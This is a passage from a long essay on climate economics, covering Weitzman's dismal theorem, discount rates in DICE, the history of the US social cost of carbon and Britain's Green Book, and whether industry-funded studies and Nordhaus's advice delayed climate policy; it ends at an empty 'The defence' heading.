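DICE assumes a planner with perfect foresight, so a small chance of ruin does not affect its results unless the modeller adds an allowance for it. In 2009 Weitzman argued that such a chance could matter more than everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate.

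Nobody has observed a world 6 or 10 °C warmer, so economists have to estimate both the likely damage and the spread of possible damage from very little evidence. Weitzman showed that, under standard statistical assumptions, this scarcity of evidence produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

If η is 2, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for people with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much for people with a hundredth. In a made-up example, consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth, a 0.1% chance of falling to a hundredth, and so on, with each further tenfold fall ten times less likely. The expected value of a dollar that is certain to reach those people is the sum of each probability times the good the dollar would do. The terms are 1, 10, 100 and so on, so the total grows without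 limit. If each further fall were a thousand times less likely instead, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would settle at about 1.1.

Discounting cannot make the total loss finite in the fat-tailed case. A δ of 3% reduces the weight of welfare two hundred years from now to about 1/370, but multiplying an unlimited loss by that fraction still gives an unlimited loss.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. An economist can always get a finite answer by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum, but the answer then depends on that minimum, and nobody has data that would show where to set it. In the example, ignoring everything worse than a fall to a hundredth gives a total of 11, while including the next step down gives 111.

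Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, which they plainly don't do. The same reasoning would require unlimited spending against asteroids, engineered diseases and any other danger that might end civilisation. When he tried extreme assumptions in DICE, he found that ruin required a very sensitive climate, very steep damage and governments that failed to respond as the evidence came in.

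Nordhaus's objection to the infinite result is convincing, and Weitzman did not take infinity literally either. His reply is weaker against the more modest claim that the answer depends on how an economist treats outcomes about which there is almost no evidence. It also relies on the hope that governments would respond in time, which is awkward in a dispute about why they were slow. Still, Weitzman's argument gives a reason to buy insurance without showing how much to buy, so it doesn't yield a carbon price.

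### The Greenland ice sheet

Complete melting of the Greenland ice sheet, a standard example of climate catastrophe, would raise the sea by about seven metres and flood many of the world's largest population centres. In *Economics of the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet*, Nordhaus (2019) added a small model of the ice sheet to DICE and found that it raised the social cost of carbon by at most 5%, and usually by less than 1%. The effect was small "because melting is slow and damages are far in the future".

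William Pizer, in *Valuing the Greenland ice sheet and other complex geophysical phenomena*, explains why the number is small. Nordhaus assumed that each metre of sea-level rise costs 1% of world income, so losing all the ice would cost 7%. Even without climate policy, only half of it melts in 2,000 years. The other damages in his DICE model reach 12% of income within 400 years.

A rough calculation shows how much of this is due to discounting. Suppose the ice melts at a steady proportional rate, with half gone after 2,000 years, and η is 1. With δ at 3%, the whole future loss is equivalent to losing 0.08% of consumption every year from now on. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, the figure is 1.8%, more than twenty times as much. But a lower δ also gives more weight to the other damages, which are larger and come sooner, so Greenland's share of the social cost of carbon grows by much less.

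Impatience therefore doesn't fully explain the low figure. Over two thousand years, people could abandon the old coasts and rebuild inland, and the cost in any one year might well be modest. But 7% of income may not be an adequate price for the places they would leave behind, since the doubt about whether goods can replace lost things applies here too.

Greenland is one of several such risks. Antarctica has nearly ten times as much ice. "New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points", an article in *Inside Climate News*, reported on a 2021 study by Gernot Wagner and colleagues that covered eight tipping points, including Greenland, thawing permafrost and dieback of the Amazon rainforest. In the study's main estimate, the eight together raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it.

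Besides estimating the cost of losing the ice, Nordhaus calculated the carbon price needed to keep at least 90% of it. That price was about $39 per tonne of CO2 instead of $31, an increase that Pizer gives as 28%. If the ice melts twice as fast as Nordhaus assumed, the required price nearly triples.

Britain has similarly derived its official carbon values from the cost of meeting an emissions target. This avoids putting a price on the loss of ice, but somebody still has to choose the limit. Pizer thinks people can defend a limit on ethical, political or precautionary grounds, as long as they also consider its cost and why that cost is worth paying.

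## How governments used discount rates in regulation

A lawsuit over fuel economy standards led American regulators to use a discount rate for climate damage. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set new standards in 2006, it estimated their costs and benefits but put no dollar value on the CO2 they would prevent. According to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, an appeals court ruled in 2008 that this omission was arbitrary and told the agency to include a value. Valuing a tonne of CO2 requires discounting future damage, so agencies whose rules affected emissions now needed a discount rate.

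### From the court ruling to an official carbon value

The ruling had wide effects because federal agencies already had to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules. Aldy and Stavins (2020), in *Rolling the Dice in the Corridors of Power*, partly credit Nordhaus for this requirement. He served on President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers from 1977 to 1979, when the council was pressing agencies to analyse their rules more rigorously. Carter did not require formal cost-benefit analysis, but Reagan and Clinton later did. Aldy and Stavins add that by 2008 published estimates, including those from DICE, made it hard for an agency to claim that nobody could put a price on carbon damage.

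At first, each agency chose its own value for the social cost of carbon, and these values ranged from $0 to $159 per tonne of CO2 emitted in 2007. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) reports that the EPA once used central estimates of both $68 and $40, while the Department of Energy used $33 in one case and a range of $0 to $20 in several others.

In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on one set of values for the social cost of carbon. EPA staff ran three integrated assessment models: DICE, Tol's FUND, and PAGE, the model Stern's team had used. They added a little CO2 to each model's forecast, calculated the additional damage up to 2300, and discounted it at 2.5%, 3% and 5%. They averaged the three models' results at each rate. The 3% average, $21 per tonne in 2010, became the central value. A fourth figure, also at 3%, used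 damage from the 95th percentile of each model's results, to allow for unlikely but severe outcomes.

An agency could then multiply the tonnes of emissions a rule would prevent in each year by that year's carbon value, and discount the resulting benefits to the present. The Department of Energy did this in 2014 for a rule on walk-in coolers and freezers.

The working group adopted Nordhaus's model, DICE, but not his discount rate. Its central rate of 3% was well below the 4.4% to 5.5% that successive versions of DICE implied, and its estimates of the social cost of carbon were higher than his. Aldy and Stavins put Nordhaus's estimates for a tonne emitted in 2015, in 2018 dollars, at $14 in 2008, $23 in 2014 and about $35 in 2017. The government's central values for the same tonne were $28 in 2010, $45 in 2013 and $43 in 2016. The working group also used two other models, which account for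 some of the difference. The government's use of a lower discount rate is still evidence against blaming Nordhaus's rate for weak American rules in these years.

### The American values since 2008

| Date | Discount rate | Damage counted | Value per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | Each agency's choice | Global or domestic | $0 to $159 for 2007 emissions |
| 2010 | 3% (also 2.5% and 5%) | Global | $28 for 2015 emissions, in 2018 dollars |
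| 2013 | 3% (also 2.5% and 5%) | Global | $45 for 2015 emissions, in 2018 dollars |
| 2017 | 3% and 7% | Domestic | $7 and $1 for 2020 emissions, in 2018 dollars |
| 2021 | 3% (also 2.5% and 5%) | Global | $51 for 2020 emissions, in 2020 dollars |
| 2023 | 2% (also 1.5% and 2.5%) | Global | $190 for 2020 emissions, in 2020 dollars |
| 2025 | 3% and 7%, if the law requires a value | Domestic | No official value |

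Between 2010 and 2013 the central value for the social cost of carbon rose by about 60% with no change in the discount rate, because the economists who maintained the three models had updated them. In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's general guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The EPA then ran the same three models, but counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

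GAO's figures make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Year of emissions | Global damage at 3% | Domestic damage at 3% | Domestic damage at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 | $1 |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 | $1 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 | $2 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 | $2 |

Leaving out damage to other countries divides the value by about seven. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% divides it by roughly the same amount again, although rounding to whole dollars makes this less precise. It would be misleading to say that $43 of the $49 fall for 2020 came from the narrower scope, because the split in dollars depends on which change one makes first. But an agency that kept the 3% rate would have lost six-sevenths of the carbon value without discounting the future any more heavily than before. (Aldy and Stavins give a range of $1 to $3 for the 2017 values. GAO's higher figure of $7 comes from the EPA's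 own analysis of a 2019 rule.)

The discount rate matters less for methane, which stays in the air for only about a decade and so does most of its damage early. The domestic value of a tonne of methane emitted in 2020 was $184 at 3% and $57 at 7%, a ratio of about three.

### Whose damage to count

The Ramsey equation does not determine whether a government should count climate damage worldwide or only within its own borders. The working group counted damage worldwide because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and because the United States could not solve the problem alone. It also found few reliable estimates for single countries. Canada adopted the working group's global values for similar reasons. Canadian officials pointed out that if every country counted only its own damage, some of the harm from each tonne would not appear in any country's analysis.

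Montana's utility regulator objected to crediting American rules with benefits to the whole world while other large emitters promised so little in return. Texas officials argued that this method could make a rule look worthwhile even if it cost Americans more than it gained them. Hahn and Ritz also note that most American regulation focuses on effects on American citizens, and they see no obvious reason to treat climate change differently.

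Montana's complaint about bargaining is reasonable, but a domestic value doesn't solve the problem. If each government ignores the harm it does abroad, they will all cut emissions less than is in their joint interest. A government could instead count global damage and make some of its cuts conditional on cuts by others.

### Where 3% and 7% came from

The budget office issued Circular A-4 in 2003 for regulations of every kind, and neither of its discount rates came from climate economics. It based the 3% rate on the inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt over the previous thirty years, as a measure of how savers trade present against future consumption. The 7% rate was the average pre-tax return on private capital, for use when a rule mainly displaces private investment. The 7% rate rests on the same opportunity-cost argument that Nordhaus made, but with a higher return than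 his.

The circular also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate when a rule affects later generations, because future citizens cannot take part in today's decisions. The Obama working group used this flexibility to justify its 2.5% rate. Under Trump, the EPA also used 2.5%, but only in a supplementary test, and did not base its decisions on the result. Budget office staff told GAO that agencies could use other rates as long as they explained why, so two administrations with opposite aims could both claim to follow the circular.

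In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised the government to find a new approach to discounting. As the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains, the Academies thought the circular did not deal adequately with very long periods. Three years later GAO found that no federal body was responsible for acting on the advice.

President Biden revived the working group in 2021. As an interim measure, it restored the earlier global values, adjusted for inflation. These were $14 at a 5% discount rate, $51 at 3% and $76 at 2.5%. A federal court in Louisiana struck the values down, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2022, according to National Law Review.

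In 2023 the EPA produced new estimates with updated models and a near-term discount rate of 2%, the median in Drupp's survey of experts. Its central value was $190, with $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. At 2.5%, the value rose from $76 to $120, mostly because of new evidence on climate and damages. Lowering the rate to 2% raised it to $190. Each step added nearly 60%, but this comparison only roughly isolates the effect of discounting, because the EPA's new rates decline over time and the old ones did not. The budget office also revised Circular A-4 that year and lowered the standard rate for all regulations to 2%.

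### Did the carbon value change any decisions?

An official value shows that economic advice reached the government, but agencies could calculate it faithfully and still make the same decisions they would have made without it. Hahn and Ritz tested for this possibility in major federal rules from May 2008 to April 2013. They found 36 rules with usable figures, covering 53 policies, more than half of which set efficiency standards for equipment such as dishwashers and electric motors.

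For each policy they compared total benefits and costs, with and without the value of the CO2. Including it never changed whether benefits exceeded costs. Benefits were greater for fifty of the policies but not for three, which limited hazardous pollution from boilers and power stations.

The carbon benefits averaged about 14% of net benefits and reached 70% in one case. But the policies had other large benefits, such as lower fuel and electricity bills or less air pollution. Even the three vehicle rules that the government had adopted explicitly for climate reasons would have passed a cost-benefit test on fuel savings alone.

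The discount rate made little difference either. Hahn and Ritz found that it mattered for one product, a type of drinks vending machine. When they discounted its other costs and benefits at 7%, adding the carbon benefits discounted at 3% turned a loss of $3 million into a gain of $9 million.

These results depend heavily on fuel savings, and economists disagree about whether agencies should count them in full. A driver who passes up a more efficient car may want something else from the car she buys, such as safety. Hahn and Ritz therefore tested the extreme assumption that fuel savings were worth nothing. Under that assumption, the value placed on carbon determined the result of one of seven analyses, the one for cars sold from 2017 to 2025. It also determined the result of all three of the EPA's longer calculations, which assumed that vehicle standards would stay in force until 2050.

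A carbon value can also influence how strict a rule is. For 43 policies, Hahn and Ritz could compare the option the agency chose with those it rejected. Including the carbon value changed which option had the highest net benefit for 12 policies. Agencies chose the new highest-ranked option in six of those 12, but they might have chosen some of these options anyway, since the law often requires them to weigh other factors.

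To estimate the effect, Hahn and Ritz asked how much more often agencies choose an option when it ranks first. Agencies had picked the top-ranked option 58% of the time. With an average of 4.7 options per policy, each of the others had about an 11% chance. The likelihood that carbon changed the decision is then

(58% − 11%) × 12/43 ≈ 13%

or about one case in eight. They call this estimate crude, and most of the policies in this part of the study came from the Department of Energy. They also searched the published analyses for any statement that carbon had been important or decisive in the final choice, and found none.

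If the carbon value rarely affected a decision, the discount rate used to calculate it can't have affected many either. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that discounting held back American regulation, but it has two limits. First, Hahn and Ritz could observe only the rules that agencies wrote, not any that a low carbon value had discouraged. They doubt that there were many, because laws and court orders generally determine what agencies regulate. Second, the carbon values in their sample were low. The EPA's 2023 value was roughly six times the 2010 value after inflation. In a rule where carbon makes up 14% of net benefits, an increase of that size would make the carbon benefits about as large as all the other net benefits combined.

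Hahn and Ritz suggest that the value may have appealed to the White House because it gave the appearance of action, and that Congress may have accepted it because it had little effect. Officials may also have thought it right to count the damage, or expected the value to rise and have more effect later.

### The Clean Power Plan

Carbon values matter more when a rule's main purpose is to cut CO2 and the cuts don't pay for themselves. One such rule was the Clean Power Plan, proposed by the Obama administration in 2014, which would have limited emissions from existing power stations. Aldy and Stavins cite work from that year by William Pizer and colleagues showing that the choice of carbon value could determine whether the plan's climate benefits exceeded its costs.

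Suppose a rule prevents CO2 emissions at a cost of $20 a tonne. It passes a cost-benefit test at a global value of $50 a tonne, but fails at a domestic value of $7 and fails by a wider margin at $1. If the agency also counts the illnesses that cleaner air would prevent, the rule may pass at any of these values, which is one reason the pricing of health benefits matters so much to climate policy.

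The EPA used the $7 and $1 values in its analysis when it repealed the Clean Power Plan in 2019. Texas officials had criticised the plan's original analysis for counting global damage and had asked for results at a 7% discount rate. The case shows that the scope of the damage counted and the discount rate can reverse the result of a cost-benefit test on an important rule.

The evidence that the low carbon values caused the repeal is weaker. The executive order that withdrew the old values in March 2017 also revoked several of Obama's climate policies. The administration had decided to deregulate before the EPA calculated the new values, so the low values look more like a result of that decision than a reason for it.

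The Clean Power Plan and Hahn and Ritz's findings are compatible. An efficiency standard that saves people money will pass a cost-benefit test at any discount rate, but whether a rule that imposes a net cost for the sake of the climate passes depends on the rate. American agencies wrote many more rules that save people money, but a country that wants to stop emitting CO2 eventually needs rules that impose a net cost.

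### Withdrawal since 2025

In January 2025 Trump disbanded the working group again. On 29 January the Department of Transportation stopped using carbon values and returned to the 2003 version of Circular A-4, according to *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law). In May Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, went further. He instructed agencies across the federal government to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). His memo ended the use of the $190 value, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025).

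Clark told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions, even when court rulings oblige them to count the tonnes emitted. He expected "few to none" of their cases to still require a dollar value, and in those he told agencies to follow the 2003 circular and, in general, to count only domestic damage. He justified this guidance by listing eight uncertainties that he considered too great for a useful estimate. The first is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and the last is the choice of discount rate.

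Uncertainty is a reason to give a range of values rather than none, as with the health benefits that the EPA stopped pricing. In 2021, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% raised the official carbon value from $14 to $76. Even the EPA's earlier calculation, which used a 7% rate and counted only domestic damage, gave $1. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped create the federal carbon value, said in an article by Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

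On 12 February 2026 the EPA also removed the legal basis for its climate rules on vehicles. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to address air pollution that it expects to endanger public health or welfare. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) calls the agency's formal judgement on this an endangerment finding. The EPA had made one for greenhouse gases in 2009. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the reversal of that finding the largest deregulatory action in American history. The decision ended all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars, trucks and their engines.

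According to GAO (2026), the EPA said it repealed the standards to put into effect the best reading of the Clean Air Act. Trump also claimed that the repeal would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs. But McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure leaves out every benefit of the standards, and that by one of the agency's own calculations the repeal could cost the country billions. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* similarly reported that the costs in the agency's analysis exceeded the savings.

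Because Clark had told agencies not to price climate damage, those costs presumably consist largely of the extra fuel that drivers will buy. Hahn and Ritz had found that the vehicle standards passed a cost-benefit test without any carbon value, and the repeal could fail one without a carbon value too. The government went ahead with the repeal anyway. According to E&E News' *White House wrote half of EPA's cost-benefit analysis for climate rule rollback*, the White House wrote 30 of the 63 pages of analysis for the proposed repeal. Those pages included a new method for adding up costs and benefits.

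### Britain's falling rate and its carbon targets

The British Treasury sets discount rates in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. In 2003 it lowered the standard rate from 6% to 3.5%. It derives this rate from the Ramsey equation, adding a δ of 1.5%, which includes an allowance for catastrophe, to growth of 2% multiplied by an η of 1. Although the finance minister had commissioned the Stern Review, Stern's team used a much lower rate than the Treasury's standard rate.

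The Green Book rate falls over time to allow for uncertainty about the distant future, reasoning similar to Weitzman's. It is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75, 2.5% up to year 125, 2% up to year 200, 1.5% up to year 300 and 1% after that. The table applies these rates, and constant rates that American agencies have used, to damage of one million dollars or pounds.

| Damage occurs in | 7% | 3% | Green Book rates | 2% |
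|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 131,000 | 412,000 | 356,000 | 552,000 |
| 100 years | 1,150 | 52,000 | 51,000 | 138,000 |
| 200 years | 1.30 | 2,700 | 6,200 | 19,000 |

Climate damage a century away has almost the same present value under the British schedule as under the central American rate of 2010, but damage two centuries away has more than twice the present value under the British schedule.

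The discount rate influences carbon values less in Britain than it would in the United States, because British officials stopped basing them on estimates of climate damage. In 2007 the government adopted a carbon price based on the Stern Review, but in 2009 it switched to what GAO calls a target-consistent approach, which France also uses. Under this approach, the carbon value is the estimated cost of preventing the last tonne that must be prevented to meet an emissions target, assuming the country meets the target as cheaply as possible. Economists therefore do not have to estimate how a tonne will affect people in 2150 or decide how much those people should count.

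After Parliament committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, the government sharply raised its carbon values. The central figure published in 2021 was £241 per tonne for 2020, rising to £378 for 2050. Officials still use the Green Book rate of 3.5% to compare a project's costs and benefits in different years. Discounted to 2020 at that rate, a tonne saved in 2050 is worth about £135, less than the £241 for a tonne saved in 2020.

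A carbon value derived from an emissions target is also harder to change quietly. The Trump administration cut the American value from $50 to as little as $1 by changing two assumptions in the same three models. To make a comparable cut, a British government would have to weaken its emissions target or explain why meeting it had become so much cheaper.

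## How the advice to go slowly entered politics

Unlike regulators, who have to publish their calculations, politicians rarely have to explain where they got an economic argument. A senator may hear it from a witness, a lobbyist or a newspaper column, before or after making up his mind. Aldy and Stavins cite a Harvard colleague, Dutch Leonard, who compared economic analysis to a light bulb that helps officials see which policy is better, or a rock they can throw at opponents of a policy they have already chosen. Aldy and Stavins think that economists who testify in Congress increasingly supply analysis for the second use.

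They looked for Nordhaus's influence in his own work for government, in officials' direct use of his research and in the slower spread of his ideas. They found one case of direct use, the federal carbon value. They thought the spread of ideas had mattered more, but it is much harder to document. Economists can also influence policy by talking officials out of a measure, which may leave no trace.

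### Early advice to wait

In 1977, the year Nordhaus joined President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, he published the conclusion that an efficient climate programme would require little change in energy use for 20 to 40 years. Aldy and Stavins give no evidence that he told Carter this. His duties included energy, but they write that he served before governments took any serious interest in climate change.

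The evidence is better for 1983, when the National Academy of Sciences published *Changing Climate*. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) contrasts what scientists and economists wrote in the report. The oceanographer Roger Revelle discussed the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would flood ports and river deltas around the world. Schelling argued against assuming that the solution had to involve burning less fossil fuel. Nordhaus wrote that a fuel tax would reduce emissions, but that adapting to a hotter world or deliberately modifying the climate would probably be more economical. The physicist William Nierenberg, who chaired the panel, sided with the economists in his summary, and the Reagan administration used the report to promote coal.

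Franta complains that neither economist had a detailed analysis behind this advice. Yohe (2026), in *Remembering William D. Nordhaus*, describes the chapter he and Nordhaus wrote for the report as one of the first integrated assessment models designed to handle uncertainty. Both accounts can be true. Yohe says they tested which of ten sources of uncertainty mattered most for emissions, CO2 and temperature. Such a test doesn't estimate the harm from warming, and without that estimate nobody could know that adapting would be cheaper. In the passages that Franta quotes, neither economist mentions a discount rate.

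### The 1996 case for later cuts

The most influential technical argument for waiting probably came from a short paper in *Nature*. In January 1996, the climate scientist Tom Wigley and the economists Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds examined how the world could keep CO2 from rising above a chosen ceiling. The UN's climate panel had published emission paths for several ceilings, and on these paths emissions soon fell below their expected course. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds drew other paths to the same ceilings. On most of them, emissions followed the expected course for years longer and then fell faster.

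They gave several reasons why the later paths would be cheaper. Power stations last for decades, so replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. Clean technology would improve in the meantime. Oceans and plants would have longer to absorb CO2 released early, so the world could emit somewhat more in total. Capital also earns a return, so a government that planned to cut emissions later could invest the money until then, as Nordhaus also argued.

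Only this last reason involves discounting, and it discounts the cost of cutting emissions rather than climate damage. Because the three authors fixed the ceiling in advance, as Nordhaus had in 1975, they did not have to decide how much weight to give people in 2100. They also warned against treating the paper as a case for doing nothing. Cheap cuts later would depend on research now, and new power stations would have to be cleaner than the old ones.

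Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in *Nature* the following year that nobody yet knew which ceiling would be safe, and that energy systems change slowly. They argued that if the world waited and scientists later concluded that the ceiling had to be lower, emissions would have to fall ruinously fast. Grubb also objected that clean technology improves largely because people build it. These objections seem right, but they apply mainly to a government that waits without preparing, which the original paper had advised against.

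In 1997 consultants working for American car manufacturers wrote, without that qualification, that there was "no need to depart from baseline emissions until well after 2010". They also claimed that emissions could keep rising until 2020 even if CO2 were to be held at 350 parts per million. Franta points out that this makes little sense, since the air already contained more than 360 parts per million and continued emissions would push CO2 higher. The consultants' first claim closely resembles the argument in *Nature*, but Franta does not trace it to that paper, so the connection is an inference from timing and wording.

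### Studies paid for by the oil industry

The consultants worked for Charles River Associates, an American firm whose figures politicians quoted against climate policies for more than two decades. Franta, a historian, followed those figures through the Congressional Record, transcripts of hearings and the trade press. He also interviewed Paul Bernstein, one of the consultants. (Franta discloses that he has been a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, to which his findings may be relevant.)

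In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, paid the firm's David Montgomery to estimate the cost of cutting CO2 emissions by 20%. He concluded that the cut would require a tax of $200 per ton of carbon, or about $55 per tonne of CO2, and would reduce national output by 1.7% by 2020. He also claimed that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit until 2100, and at most 0.5% of output after that. With those figures, the policy fails a cost-benefit test even without discounting, because the cost is more than three times the largest benefit it could bring.

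The later models put no dollar value on the benefits. For the 1997 study of the proposed Kyoto treaty, the consultants assumed that emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030 without the treaty. They then calculated how much energy prices would have to rise to bring emissions down to the treaty's limits, mostly by making people use less energy. Clean energy could provide some of the cuts, but they assumed it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in their optimistic case. The resulting carbon price was $55 to $95 per tonne of CO2 in 2010 and $117 to $158 in 2030.

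These studies made climate policy look bad without relying on discounting. Benefits that an economist leaves out count as zero at every discount rate. Discounting would have weakened the industry's message by shrinking the large yearly losses it projected. Mobil's advertisement in *The New York Times* cited a loss of $460 billion in 2030, which is about $92 billion when discounted to 1997 at Nordhaus's 5%.

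Politicians and lobbyists quoted studies by Montgomery or Charles River in one campaign after another:

| Policy | Predicted loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's energy tax, 1993 | Nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998 | Died in the Senate |
| Kyoto treaty, 1997 | $105 billion of GDP in 2010, $460 billion in 2030 | The US never ratified it |
| McCain–Lieberman permit bill, 2003 | Up to 610,000 jobs by 2020 | The Senate rejected it, 55 to 43 |
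| Second McCain–Lieberman bill, 2005 | 1.3 million jobs in 2020 | The Senate rejected it, 60 to 38 |
| Waxman–Markey permit bill, 2009 | 2.3 to 2.7 million jobs each year to 2030 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Paris Agreement, 2017 | 6.5 million jobs by 2040 | Trump announced that the US would leave |

Franta thoroughly documents how these figures were used. The 1991 report disclosed the API's funding, but in a letter to *The New York Times* the association's executive vice president called Charles River "an economics research organization" without mentioning who had paid. In 2013 Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma told Congress that, to his knowledge, nobody had challenged the firm, although an environmental group had published a critique of its work eight years earlier.

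Franta identifies who paid for the 1993, 1997 and 2017 studies, but not who paid for those on the three permit bills. He also says that the firm played a key role in defeating these policies, but he documents only that opponents quoted it. Inhofe would hardly have supported a carbon price if the estimated job losses had been half as large. In Leonard's terms, the studies were mostly rocks, although an undecided senator from a coal state may have treated one as a light bulb.

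Bernstein told Franta that he thought the analyses were sound but regretted that they "just talked about the costs". He thought people should have used the models to compare ways of reaching the same climate target, not to argue for doing nothing. He added that other modelling groups, including one at MIT, did similar work. The oil industry could therefore pay for an ordinary calculation of costs and publicise it without counting the benefits of cutting emissions.

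### The rejection of Kyoto

On 13 March 2001, President Bush announced his opposition to Kyoto in a letter to four senators, including Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. Nordhaus found no record of a fact sheet or other economic analysis accompanying the letter. The administration published its analysis almost a year later, in the 2002 *Economic Report of the President*. In Nordhaus's reading, it suggested that Kyoto was costly but did not show that binding limits were a bad investment.

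Economic claims could still have influenced the decision. In July 1997 Hagel and the Democrat Robert Byrd sponsored a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0, and Bush's letter repeated both objections. Hagel had argued for the resolution using Charles River's estimate that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by one percent a year, and later by three. So an industry-funded estimate reached the Senate debate, and that debate plausibly shaped Bush's letter. But no senator opposed the resolution, so it would surely have passed without the estimate.

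Franta also cites a 2001 State Department memorandum about a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that fought climate policy. According to him, the administration privately told the group that it had followed the group's requests. This is the most direct evidence of outside influence on the decision, and it concerns lobbying by companies with money at stake. Bush later announced a voluntary programme that aimed only to slow the growth of emissions, as the industry had proposed.

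Nordhaus also criticized the Kyoto Protocol. In 2006 he called it a fundamental flaw that the treaty did not link its emissions limits to any economic or environmental objective. Opponents of the treaty could quote such criticism without mentioning that he wanted to replace it with a carbon price.

### What the Stern Review did for Britain's climate law

The British government announced a climate bill two weeks after publishing the Stern Review. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in November 2008, committing the country to cut emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. Stern's low discount rate may therefore seem to have produced a law, just as Nordhaus's high rate is said to have prevented some.

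The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for such a law since 2005, and the Conservative opposition had backed the idea before the Review appeared. In 2003, three years before Stern reported, the government had adopted a goal of cutting CO2 by 60%. In 2008 it raised the target to 80% on the advice of a new expert committee, which had worked out Britain's share of a global reduction without needing a value for pure time preference (δ).

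The Review may still have helped. A senior Treasury economist had argued that cutting emissions would cost far less than the damage it prevented, which made it harder for finance officials to object. Tony Blair, then prime minister, used the Review on its release to argue for radical international measures within 10 to 15 years. But his government had commissioned the work and already wanted to act. Nordhaus called the Review a political document and complained that the government had published it without review by independent experts. Judged by the same standard as Montgomery's studies, it was at least partly meant to support a position already held, although it counted both costs and benefits. Its clearest effect on official practice was the carbon price that the government based on it in 2007 and dropped two years later.

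Claims about the Stern Review's effect abroad rest largely on reputation. El País' *Nicholas Stern, economista*, an interview from April 2026, credits the Review with helping to bring global warming from the laboratory to the offices of governments and chief executives, but names no decision that it changed. Stern told the newspaper that his analysis was even more robust than in 2006, and the Guardian concluded on the Review's anniversary in October that the analysis had proved sound. Both judgments concern whether the Review was right, not whether governments acted on it. European Union leaders did agree to a 20% cut in emissions in March 2007, less than five months after the Review, but they had already endorsed a 2 °C limit on warming in 1996.

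### The charge against Nordhaus

The American journalist Eugene Linden made the charge most bluntly when Nordhaus won the Nobel prize. Linden (2018) wrote in *A Nobel for aiding climate denial and delay* that Nordhaus's work had contributed to "a lost decade" by giving intellectual legitimacy to people who denied the problem or wanted to wait. Unlike most critics, Linden gave an example. In 1997 William Niskanen, chairman of the Cato Institute, cited Nordhaus's estimates when he told Congress that action was premature because "the costs of doing nothing appear to be quite small".

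In this documented case, the part of Nordhaus's work used to support a political argument was his estimate of damage. In 1993 he had put the cost of 3 °C of warming at 0.25% of American national income, or perhaps 1% with unmeasured effects included. Linden objects only that Nordhaus set the damage too low and the cost of prevention too high, and doesn't mention the discount rate.

*The humble economist* (Boyce, 2017) describes a subtler route into politics, through the carbon price. When economists recommend a price, they also recommend an amount of warming, but few people notice because they see only the price. DICE's optimal price at the time was $37 per tonne of CO2 in 2020 and about $104 in 2050. A politician might think this was a serious climate policy without learning that it led to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, only about 0.6 °C less than with no policy. Keeping warming below 2.5 °C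 would have required a price of $229 in 2020 and $1,006 in 2050. Boyce calls the recommendation of very modest prices "climate change denial lite" and says policymakers take such prices seriously, citing the use of DICE in calculating the federal carbon value.

The anthropologist Jason Hickel went further in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 and blamed the models for decades of inaction. William Nordhaus's nephew, Ted Nordhaus (2026), argues in *The Original Environmental Economist*, an obituary in Breakthrough Journal, that Hickel's criticisms of the model are mostly cover for an objection to economic growth itself. That may be true of Hickel's motives, but it doesn't settle whether the models delayed climate policy. The passages he quotes from Hickel don't settle it either. In them, Hickel says that the models showed rapid emission cuts slowing economic growth, and he contrasts William Nordhaus's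 gradualism with the UN climate panel's call for immediate action, but he names no government decision that the models influenced.

### The defence

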